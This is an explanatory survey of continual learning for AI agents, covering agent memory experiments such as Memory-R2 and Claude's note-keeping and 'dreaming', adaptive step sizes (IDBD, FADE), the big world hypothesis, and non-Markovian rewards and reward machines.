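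To find out which parts mattered, they used a larger answering model and changed one thing at a time:

| Version | F1 | Needed evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, without the repeats | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| No gradual increase in length | 24.1 | 46.5% |
| One prompt for extracting and editing | 39.1 | 18.0% |
| Training only the memory editor | 45.3 | 16.1% |
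| Training only the fact extractor | 28.3 | 56.5% |

The repeats raised F1 by about 3 points, though some of that gain may come from the extra training examples. Increasing the length of the training conversations from 8 to 16 to 32 sessions made a far bigger difference. An agent that started with 32 sessions improved at first, then collapsed as early mistakes corrupted the memory for everything that followed. In the last two rows, the agent did reasonably well with an untrained extractor and badly with an untrained editor. This suggests that editing suffers more than fact extraction when it goes untrained, although Yan and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same rows.

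### What Claude models write down

Anthropic studied how models keep notes during use, while their weights stay fixed. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes four layers of memory: complete session logs, selected notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and text that the harness adds to the model's context at the start of a session.

In one test, the models answered questions about a database in CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over a series of tasks. According to IT之家, the average scores were:

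| Model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 |

This is the study's most informative comparison because it tests each model with and without memory. Memory raised both scores by nearly 0.19, while the difference between the models was about 0.01. However, the result comes from a developer testing its own models on one kind of task, and it may also depend on the instructions. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments. Stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules.

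Anthropic also had two models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player earns badges by defeating the leaders of a series of gyms. Each model had a folder in which it could write and read notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account, gives these results after roughly 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Characters | Badges |
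|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | nearly 1 million | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | about 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often created a separate file for each battle, item and character. The game kept changing, so the notes soon became outdated and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 consecutive steps without making a move. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It left out its money and position, and notes on these would have had little value because it could read both from the screen at any time.

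The runs don't show that shorter notes caused the better result. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that the developer described one run per model, which is not a statistical comparison. Fable 5 is also more than a year newer than Sonnet 3.7, and a better model could write better notes and win more battles for unrelated reasons. Giving each model the other's notes, and repeating the game many times, would help separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the model.

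### Correcting notes between sessions

A false note can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent may trust it every time it reads it. Later in the game, the player has to cross a cave system from west to east. Qubit describes how Claude used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side. Whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the other side of the cave.

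Anthropic then had the model review the same folder of notes offline, a process the company calls dreaming. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected notes, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This is better evidence about a note than the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the two runs used the same folder before and after a review. But there was only one run of each kind, and the review could have changed other notes. The model also needed the original log to notice the error. If a compaction had replaced the log with a summary that contained the same mistake, the model would have had nothing to check the note against.

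Dreaming has been available to some developers as a research preview since May 2026. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that dreaming looks for patterns across sessions and agents, such as recurring mistakes. Developers can apply its changes automatically or check them first. For the coding assistant, an offline review on Friday evening could find that the developer had undone an edit to a file she had mentioned on Monday, and add a note about it.

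A review can also reorganise a large body of material. IT之家 reports that Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. Its answers to 25 questions met 13% of the grading criteria with 2 review sessions and 48% with 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised this to 61%, while search alone reached 54%. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives the search-only figure as 53%.

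The wiki alone therefore did worse than ordinary search. The gain from combining them equals about two of the 25 questions, so it may be partly due to chance. On questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, Lorica reports a larger difference, 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. According to PyTorchKR, the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually contained the answer. A wiki also takes more computing to build and maintain, so it is worth building only if users often ask questions that combine several sources.

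### Storing, finding and using

An agent can have the right note in memory and still fail because it doesn't see the note. Continual-ARC is a benchmark that tests whether agents get better at puzzles through experience, and some of its puzzles return later. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically selected only six memory entries to show the agent before each task. When a puzzle returned and the right rule was in memory, the agent saw that rule on 40 of 154 occasions (26%). Better notes would not have helped on the other 114 occasions, when the agent did not see the rule.

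The same thing could happen to the coding assistant. On Friday, the developer asks it to fix a failing test. A search for notes similar to her request might return earlier test failures but miss the instruction about the configuration file, which shares few words with the request. Showing the assistant a short list of standing instructions at the start of every session would avoid this. The assistant could also search its notes again after deciding which file to edit, using the file's name in the query.

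An agent's memory can fail for reasons other than poor judgement about what matters. Lorica reports a contract analysis task in which several agents updated a shared table at the same time and overwrote one another's work, so the table kept 41 of the 57 required facts. A version with a separate page for each contract kept all 57. Old notes can also become false. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

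In experiments with Memory-R2, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues got an F1 of 45.2 on LoCoMo with the trained memory and an untrained answering model. When they also trained the answering model, F1 rose to 50.6 because the model made better use of equally good notes.

These differences also affect credit. Memory-R2 scores a write by whether the answering model gets the question right, so a useful note can lose credit because the search didn't find it. The agent may still learn to word its notes so that the search finds them. HiMPO avoids this problem by giving the model the whole memory at every step, which works only while the memory is short.

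A developer can check each possibility separately. If Monday's instruction isn't in any note, the assistant failed to store it. If the note exists but was not in the context window on Friday, the assistant or its harness failed to find it. If the note was in the window and the assistant edited the file anyway, training it to write more notes would not fix the problem.

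## How much weight old experience should get

An agent that finds an old record must decide how much weight to give it. A developer may want a different style of reply than she did last month, while her rule about the configuration file still applies. The agent can give recent events more weight. It can also weight experience differently for each feature, revising some estimates quickly and others hardly at all.

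### Weighting by age

Suppose an agent estimates how often a developer wants a short reply. After each observation $y$, it moves its estimate $v$ part of the way towards it:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \alpha\,(y_t - v_t) = (1-\alpha)\,v_t + \alpha\,y_t$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the same number as the learning rate in temporal-difference learning. A new observation enters with weight $\alpha$, and every later update multiplies that weight by $1-\alpha$. An observation that is $k$ steps old therefore has the weight

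$$\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$$

| Age in steps | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 |

An observation's weight halves every 6.6 steps with the larger step size and every 69 steps with the smaller one. A plain average gives every observation the same weight, regardless of age.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies to a developer, who says after each one whether she wanted it short. She wants short replies 80% of the time in the first 500 and 20% of the time in the last 500. The assistant writes a short reply whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that she wants one.

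| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error just before the change | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Replies after the change until the expected estimate reaches 50% | 7 | 69 | 500 |

The larger step size is better here, because an error of 0.09 rarely pushes an estimate of 0.8 below 0.5. But if her preference were weaker, falling from 60% to 40%, the same noise would put the estimate on the wrong side of 0.5 about 19% of the time, and the assistant would choose the wrong length in roughly 190 of the 1,000 replies. With the smaller step size, it would choose wrongly in fewer than 100, most of them soon after the change.

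For a target that drifts at random, there is an exact answer. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give a formula that Sutton derived in 1981. If the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and the target moves by a random amount with standard deviation $s$ at each step, the best step size is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-s^2 + \sqrt{s^4 + 4s^2}}{2}$$

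This gives about 0.01 for $s = 0.01$, 0.095 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.62 for $s = 1$. A step size of 0.1 therefore suits a target that moves about a tenth as much as the noise at each step. But $s$ is usually unknown, and different parts of the agent's experience may drift at different rates.

### A separate step size for each input

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm that learns a step size for every input, called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). The agent predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Once it sees the true value $y^*$, it computes the error $\delta = y^* - y$ and updates four quantities for each input $i$, in this order:

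$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i$$

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,\big[1 - \alpha_i x_i^2\big]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

The third line is the ordinary correction, which moves each weight to reduce the error. The trace $h_i$ is a fading sum of recent corrections to that weight. The plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. If the new correction $\delta x_i$ has the same sign as $h_i$, the weight is still moving the same way and larger steps would have got it there sooner, so $\beta_i$ rises. If the signs differ, the weight has overshot and $\beta_i$ falls.

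The step size is the exponential of $\beta_i$, so it is always positive, and a given change in $\beta_i$ changes it by a fixed percentage. The meta step size $\theta$ controls how fast $\beta_i$ changes. For example, with $\theta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$, $x_i = 1$ and $h_i = 0.2$, $\beta_i$ rises by 0.01 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.101. Sutton interprets the method as a form of cross-validation, since each new example tests the step sizes learned from earlier ones.

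Sutton's test task has 20 random inputs. Fifteen are irrelevant, with a true weight of 0, and the other five have true weights of +1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of these five weights changes sign. A single step size has to be large enough to follow the changes, but this also makes the 15 irrelevant weights fluctuate with every error. He reported that IDBD did better than the ordinary rule with one step size and that it found the optimal learning rates.

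In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) reran the task for 200,000 steps. The mean squared error was 3.63 with a single step size and 1.49 with IDBD. Always predicting zero would give an error of 5, so the agent with a single step size had learned fairly little.

Degris and colleagues compared IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, two standard training methods that also scale the step for each weight. Both divide the step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. In Sutton's task, all inputs vary equally and share the same error, so both methods give every weight the same step size. In a task with one drifting target, faster drift caused larger errors, which made RMSProp take smaller steps when the agent needed larger ones.

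Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning*, treat a learned step size as a measure of a feature's relevance. They extend IDBD to predicting return, and report that it separated relevant from irrelevant features in a grid world and in a prediction task on a real robot. The idea may also scale to many inputs. *Evidence That Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta Is an Attribute-Efficient Linear Learner* presents data suggesting that IDBD performs much like Winnow, an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

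A large step size indicates that a weight is still changing, but a small one may belong to either an irrelevant input or a relevant one whose correct weight never changes. For example, if an input's correct weight is always 1, the input is relevant, but once the agent has learned that weight, the remaining corrections are noise and the step size shrinks.

IDBD is also hard to tune. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best meta step size shifted by five orders of magnitude. A run of corrections in one direction can make a step size grow until learning diverges. Sutton prevented this by limiting $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$.

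### Learning how fast to forget

Later work has generalised the method and added forgetting to it. *MetaOptimize* (2024) gives a framework for learning step sizes and other settings, with IDBD as a special case. Ramesh and colleagues instead learn a decay rate $d_i$ for each weight, in a method called Forgetting through Adaptive Decay (FADE):

$$w_i \leftarrow (1 - d_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

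A weight then reflects roughly the last $1/d_i$ steps. FADE adjusts $d_i$ much as IDBD adjusts $\alpha_i$, by tracking how a change in the decay rate would have affected the error. In Sutton's task, the decay rate settled near 0.9 for irrelevant inputs, which erased their weights almost at once, and near 0.02 for relevant ones, which gave a memory of about 50 steps. FADE alone had an error of 1.65, slightly worse than IDBD. Combining them lowered the error to 1.25, since IDBD controls how fast new information enters a weight and FADE controls how long it stays.

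Ramesh and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate another network with 20 outputs. Six outputs never changed, seven changed every 500 steps and seven changed every 7,500. FADE, which they applied only to the last layer, learned a high decay rate for the outputs that changed most often, a low one for those that never changed and one in between for the rest. Its error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0138 for the best standard method.

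In a third test, the network classified handwritten characters whose labels were shuffled every 2,500 steps. FADE averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the previous best method. But a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the last layer reached 80.1%, so most of the gain came from applying decay to that layer rather than from adapting the rate. Adaptation helped more when the starting rate was poor, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 75.0% for the worst rate tested. Applying FADE to every layer reduced accuracy to 53.5%. Ramesh and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

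Work on robots has focused on keeping such learning stable. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) considers agents that use each experience once and then discard it. It compares Adam with methods that limit the step size to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1},\; \alpha\right)$$

where $z$ holds the eligibility traces, $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $\kappa$ is a setting. In the basic version, where an update is $\alpha\delta z$, the weights can change by at most $1/\kappa$ in total after any one event. This protects the agent from a freak observation, but it also limits what the agent can learn from a single important one.

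### The big world argument

These methods all assume that the right answer keeps changing. It may change because the user does, or because of the agent's own size. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the optimal policy or its values. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed and Sutton conclude that an agent has to update its approximations continuously.

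The argument runs as follows:

1. A small agent has to treat many different situations as the same.
2. Its best estimate for such a group depends on how often each situation in it occurs.
3. As the agent moves through the world, these frequencies change.
4. The best estimate therefore changes too, even if the rules of the world stay fixed.

Suppose the developer always wants short replies when debugging and long ones when planning. If an assistant stores her preferred reply length as a single number, the right value changes whenever the project moves between these phases, even though her preferences haven't changed. The assistant does better to keep updating the number from recent interactions than to average over the whole year.

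With more memory, the assistant could avoid this particular problem by recording the phase and keeping two numbers, which would leave it nothing to track. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, accept that the case for continual learning rests on the agent being small, since a small agent has to choose what to take in, keep and discard. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to remove this dependence by describing a setting in which the agent is part of its environment and so remains limited whatever its capacity. For a deployed assistant, the narrower practical question is whether storing a missing feature, such as the phase, takes fewer resources than repeatedly relearning it.

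### Judging an agent that never finishes learning

If no fixed policy stays right, it no longer makes sense to assess an agent in the usual way, by how close it comes to the optimal policy. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose replacing the Markov decision process with a history process. Its environment is a function that takes the whole history and the next action and gives the probabilities of the next observation. Nothing has to repeat or reset, and no summary of the history has to have the Markov property. The agent still groups histories into states, and a learning rule $\sigma$ uses the history so far to pick from a set of policies over those states.

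To evaluate the agent, Bowling and Elelimy ask how much it would have gained from a systematic change to its policies. Such a change $\phi$, called a deviation, replaces each policy that the learning rule picks with another. The deviation regret is

$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(m)} \mid \phi(\sigma), h_t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(m)} \mid \sigma, h_t\big]\Big)$$

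where $h_t$ is the history the agent actually reached and $G_t^{(m)}$ the discounted reward over the next $m$ steps. The first term is the return with the deviation and the second the return without it. If this regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set, the agent is hindsight rational with respect to that set. The simplest set contains the deviations that always use one fixed policy.

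The developer whose taste changed from 80% to 20% shows how much regret depends on the set of policies used for comparison. If a reply of the right length earns 1 and only the next reply counts, an assistant that always writes short replies averages 0.5 over the 1,000 replies, and so would one that always wrote long ones. Its regret against both fixed policies is zero, although an assistant that tracked her taste would have earned nearly 0.8. If the agent's state included her latest answer, the set could also contain the policy "give her the length she last wanted". That policy earns about 0.68, so the regret against it would be 0.18, which would show the problem. Regret against the fixed policies would show the problem only later, rising to 0.3 for never writing long replies if she goes on wanting them for another 1,000.

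Bowling and Elelimy answer several objections, including that the agent doesn't know the return of a policy it didn't follow. The agent can estimate that return if it chooses its actions randomly enough, by giving more weight to actions that the other policy would have made more likely. The estimate can be very noisy. If the agent takes an action 10% of the time and the other policy always takes it, that action gets ten times the weight, and ten such replies in a row get $10^{10}$ times the weight.

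Another objection is that a deviation would have led the agent into different situations. The measure deliberately starts each comparison from the real history, so it measures whether the agent acted well where it was and does not count the earlier mistakes that put it there. This is a serious gap if the agent changes its users. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure also cannot rank two agents, because they will have faced different situations. Their paper reports no experiments, and suitable benchmarks have yet to be built.

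### Old events that must not fade

None of these averaging schemes fits the developer's instruction about the configuration file, because it is a rule that remains in force from when she stated it until someone withdraws it, not one noisy sample of a changing preference. If the instruction is 400 turns old by Friday, its weight is 0.00018 with a step size of 0.01 and about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ with a step size of 0.1. Even a plain average would give it only 1/400.

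Separate step sizes solve part of the problem. In IDBD, a weight doesn't change when its input is zero. For example, if an input indicates that a file belongs to another team, its weight changes only on turns when such a file comes up, no matter how many turns pass in between.

Weight decay removes this protection. Ramesh and colleagues object to a uniform decay rate because some weights hold stable knowledge, but their own update has a similar weakness for rare inputs. The weight shrinks at every step, while the decay rate changes only when the input is active. At a decay rate of 0.02, the value that suited the relevant inputs in Sutton's task, 400 turns without the file would leave 0.03% of the weight. The agent would get no signal to slow the decay until the file came up again. Their second test included stable outputs, but these gave feedback at every step, so the test doesn't show whether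 the weights for rare inputs would last.

The developer expects the assistant to learn the rule from one sentence. If the assistant learned only from undone edits, a step size of 0.1 would move the weight 10% of the remaining distance each time, and it would take 22 violations to cover 90% of the full distance.

It is therefore safer to store such a rule separately from the averages, in an explicit note that the assistant checks before it edits a file. The note should not expire because of its age, but it can still become outdated, for instance if the other team hands over the file. The assistant should drop the note only when it has evidence that the rule no longer applies, such as a change in the file's listed owner or a message from the developer.

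## Rewards that depend on the whole history

The developer's rule about the configuration file also changes how a designer should score the assistant's actions. The same edit to that file was harmless before she stated the rule and a mistake afterward, so a score based only on the edit can't reflect the difference.

### Where step-by-step scores fail

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action:

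$$r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t)$$

A system that grades each of an assistant's responses separately uses a reward of this kind. If the state describes only the current request, the reward fails in cases like these:

- A developer lets an assistant spend $300 a month on cloud computing. A $100 purchase is fine if it is the first of the month, but not if it is the fourth.
- An assistant apologises whenever it makes a mistake. The first apology helps, while the fifth irritates the developer.
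- An assistant says it will ask before merging its changes. If it then merges them without asking, it breaks a promise, although the same merge would have been fine if it had said nothing.

Suppose the assistant makes five mistakes, and successive apologies change the developer's satisfaction by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Apologising for only the first two mistakes raises satisfaction by a total of 3. A Markov reward that does not depend on the number of earlier apologies gives every apology the same score $r$, so $n$ apologies earn $nr$. If $r$ is positive, the agent does best by apologising five times, and if $r$ is negative, by never apologising, but in both cases the total change in the developer's satisfaction is 0.

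### A task that no Markov reward can express

In this case the state left out the count. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them, even when the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. This holds whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

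Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, but either way round is acceptable. Let $V_{12}$ be the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, the value of each policy is the sum of one part from each state, so

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

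Each side contains the same four parts. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible.

The same problem arises if a developer accepts two files that both use tabs or both use spaces, but not one of each. No separate scores for the two files can express this preference. A designer could get acceptable behaviour by rewarding only tabs, but this would penalise using spaces in both files, which is equally good. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for a designer who needs only one acceptable policy than for one who wants the reward to rank all policies correctly.

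Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such cases became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This matters when designers cannot test an agent everywhere people will use it.

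### The conditions under which reward is enough

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward, is the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

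1. Completeness: of any two outcomes, one is preferred or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step $t$ to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

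The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, and guarantee a function $u$ that gives each history a value. The fifth lets the agent build that value up one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed before it. The discount may differ from step to step.

The promise example violates the fifth condition. Suppose merging at once is 1 unit better than asking first when the agent has made no promise, because it saves time, but 3 units worse after the agent has promised to ask. The promise multiplies the difference by −3, which no discount between 0 and 1 can do. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state example violates this condition too.

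A limit on average spending can violate independence. Suppose the developer wants as much value as possible while average spending stays at or below $100 per project. She prefers plan A, which spends $100 for a value of 1, to plan B, which spends $150 for a value of 3. If each plan instead has a 50% chance of going ahead, with no spending and no value otherwise, plan B spends $75 on average for an average value of 1.5, while plan A spends $50 for 0.5, so she prefers B. A fixed penalty for actually exceeding a monthly limit doesn't cause this reversal, and applying the penalty requires only a record of what the assistant has spent.

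*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the practical consequences of such conditions for tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

### Using the full history as the state

An obvious reply is that any reward becomes Markov if the state is the full history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough for this. The reward for step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in value that it causes:

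$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the value of the complete history, but they may require a complete memory of it. Because a full history never repeats, the agent still has to learn which features of it the reward depends on.

A reward may depend on only a few features of the history. In a 30-day month with at most one purchase a day, there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.1 billion, possible purchase histories, but the budget reward depends only on whether the assistant has made 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 purchases.

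The reply works better for a language-model agent that can still read its whole transcript. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), for instance, treats the training of such agents as a Markov decision process with a reward only at the end of each episode. If the state is the full transcript, that reward can depend on anything in it, including whether the agent broke a promise. But once compaction removes the promise, two transcripts that deserve different rewards can lead to the same agent state.

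### Tracking a budget with a reward machine

If a designer knows which features matter, a reward machine can track them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small automaton with a finite set of states. A labelling function $L$ detects events in the environment, and these events move the machine from one state to the next:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t,\, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_r(u_t)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

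Here $u$ is the machine's state, not a utility. Each machine state has its own ordinary reward function, so the reward is Markov for an agent that sees both the environment state $s$ and the machine state $u$.

For the $300 budget, with purchases of $100 each, four states are enough:

| Machine state | Spent this month | If the assistant makes a purchase | If a new month begins |
|---|---|---|---|
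| $u_0$ | $0 | value of the purchase, go to $u_1$ | 0, stay in $u_0$ |
| $u_1$ | $100 | value of the purchase, go to $u_2$ | 0, go to $u_0$ |
| $u_2$ | $200 | value of the purchase, go to $u_3$ | 0, go to $u_0$ |
| $u_3$ | $300 or more | −5, stay in $u_3$ | 0, go to $u_0$ |

If the assistant makes four purchases worth 1 each, waits for the new month and makes another, its rewards are 1, 1, 1, −5, 0 and 1. The machine state also affects what it should do before the money runs out. Suppose $100 is left, a purchase worth 1 is available now, and there is a 50% chance of one worth 3 later in the month. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average, so the assistant should decline the first purchase.

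Knowing the machine also lets the agent learn more from each experience. After a purchase in $u_0$, a program can calculate what the reward and next machine state would have been in $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, which turns one real purchase into four training examples. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra examples still converges to an optimal policy. The calculation assumes that the machine state doesn't affect the environment. If the provider rejected purchases once the budget was gone, the environment state would have to include whether the budget was gone.

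A finite machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Tracking the budget to the cent would take 30,001 states. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine, so one counter could hold the number of purchases left and trigger the penalty at zero. In the paper's example task, the agent has to observe one symbol an unpredictable number of times, then a second symbol once, then a third as many times as the first. No ordinary reward machine can express this for every possible number. But the agent's state still includes the counter's value, so a shorter description doesn't by itself reduce the number of situations the agent has to learn about.

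The configuration-file rule needs only two states, "no rule" and "rule in force". Detecting the events that move the machine between them is harder. A program can read a purchase from a bill, but it has to interpret language to recognise that "the platform team has handed that over to us" withdraws the rule. A single missed event can leave the machine in the wrong state for weeks. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses settings like this, where event detection is unreliable. Separately, the reward itself can be noisy. An ordinary reward machine produces fixed rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises it to rewards that vary at random.

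### Learning step rewards from scores for whole attempts

For the apologies, nobody may know the rule in advance, and the developer may only rate whole sessions. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn both the hidden state and the step rewards from such ratings. In multiple-instance learning, the training data consist of bags of items, and only the bag has a label. Here, a trajectory is a bag, its steps are the items, and the label is the return:

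$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The learned state $u$ plays the same role as the state of a reward machine. Training adjusts $R$, $\delta$ and the starting state to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual returns.

With the earlier numbers, sessions with one to five apologies would have ratings of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0. A model that can count apologies could recover the effect of each one from the differences between these ratings. A model without memory has to give every apology the same reward, and the best fit to the five ratings is 25/55, or about +0.45. An agent trained on that reward would apologise every time and earn a rating of 0. Even the model that counts needs sessions with different numbers of apologies, because if every session contained five, it could not recover their separate effects from the ratings.

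Early and colleagues tested LSTMs on five simulated tasks. In the first four, the agent's state contains only its position, and the agent earns reward by entering a treasure zone. The table compares a model without memory to the best overall LSTM, which also feeds the current step directly into its reward prediction.

| Task | What the reward also depends on | Return error without memory | Return error with LSTM |
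|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Moving | where the treasure has moved | 22.24 | 5.307 |
| Key | whether the agent has collected a key | 7.764 | 0.391 |
| Charger | how long the agent has charged | 7.783 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander | time already spent on the landing pad | 2.297 | 0.501 |

These are mean squared errors, so the typical error on Timer fell from about 11 to 0.8. On Lunar Lander, which uses a different scale, the error on step rewards barely fell, from 7.48 to 7.37. Another LSTM used the changes in its predicted return as step rewards, much as RUDDER does. On Timer it predicted returns fairly well, with an error of 3.15, but its error on step rewards was 101.8, compared with 0.217 for the model without memory.

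The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the learned hidden state. With the best LSTM, these agents performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward and hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden state did poorly. An agent therefore needs the relevant history to choose its actions, even if another program calculates its reward correctly.

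Programs generated all the labels. The first four tasks used 5,000 trajectories each, far more than one developer could rate. Early and colleagues suggest using the method for a personal assistant whose owner's mood depends on earlier events, or for holiday ratings that give too much weight to the best moments and the ending. But they assume that the hidden state affects only the rating. That assumption fails if the fifth apology irritates the developer so much that she closes the session, because her irritation then also affects what happens next.

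*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows rewards to depend on the whole history. In its chatbot example, both the user's next message and her satisfaction depend on the whole conversation. The agent keeps a small state, such as the user's intent and the things she has mentioned, and the aim is to learn a state sufficient for high reward. Other recent work tries to reduce manual design. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the reward machine from episodes and their rewards, while *RM-VLM* (2026) builds one from a description in ordinary language and connects it to visual input.

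### Are all goals rewards?

A larger state can handle the promise, the apologies and a fixed monthly limit, but other objections to the reward hypothesis concern the preferences themselves. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers too often assume the hypothesis without considering what it excludes. They do not reject it, and they acknowledge that "dogma" is a harsh word for a claim that has guided much successful research.

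Their main example concerns completeness. Someone may find happiness and justice impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this difference because it gives every outcome a number. Similarly, a developer might have no fixed view on how much delay a more readable program is worth, but any single reward that covers both delay and readability has to set that trade-off.

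They also object to independence, citing the Allais paradox. In the usual form of the paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both choices.

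Bowling and colleagues answer a related objection, that people often behave irrationally, by distinguishing a person's goals from how she pursues them. On this view, someone who makes the Allais choices may have a coherent goal but pursue it badly. That is plausible if she would change her mind once she saw the inconsistency. If she would still care about certainty for its own sake, a reward that meets the five conditions would replace her goal with a different one.

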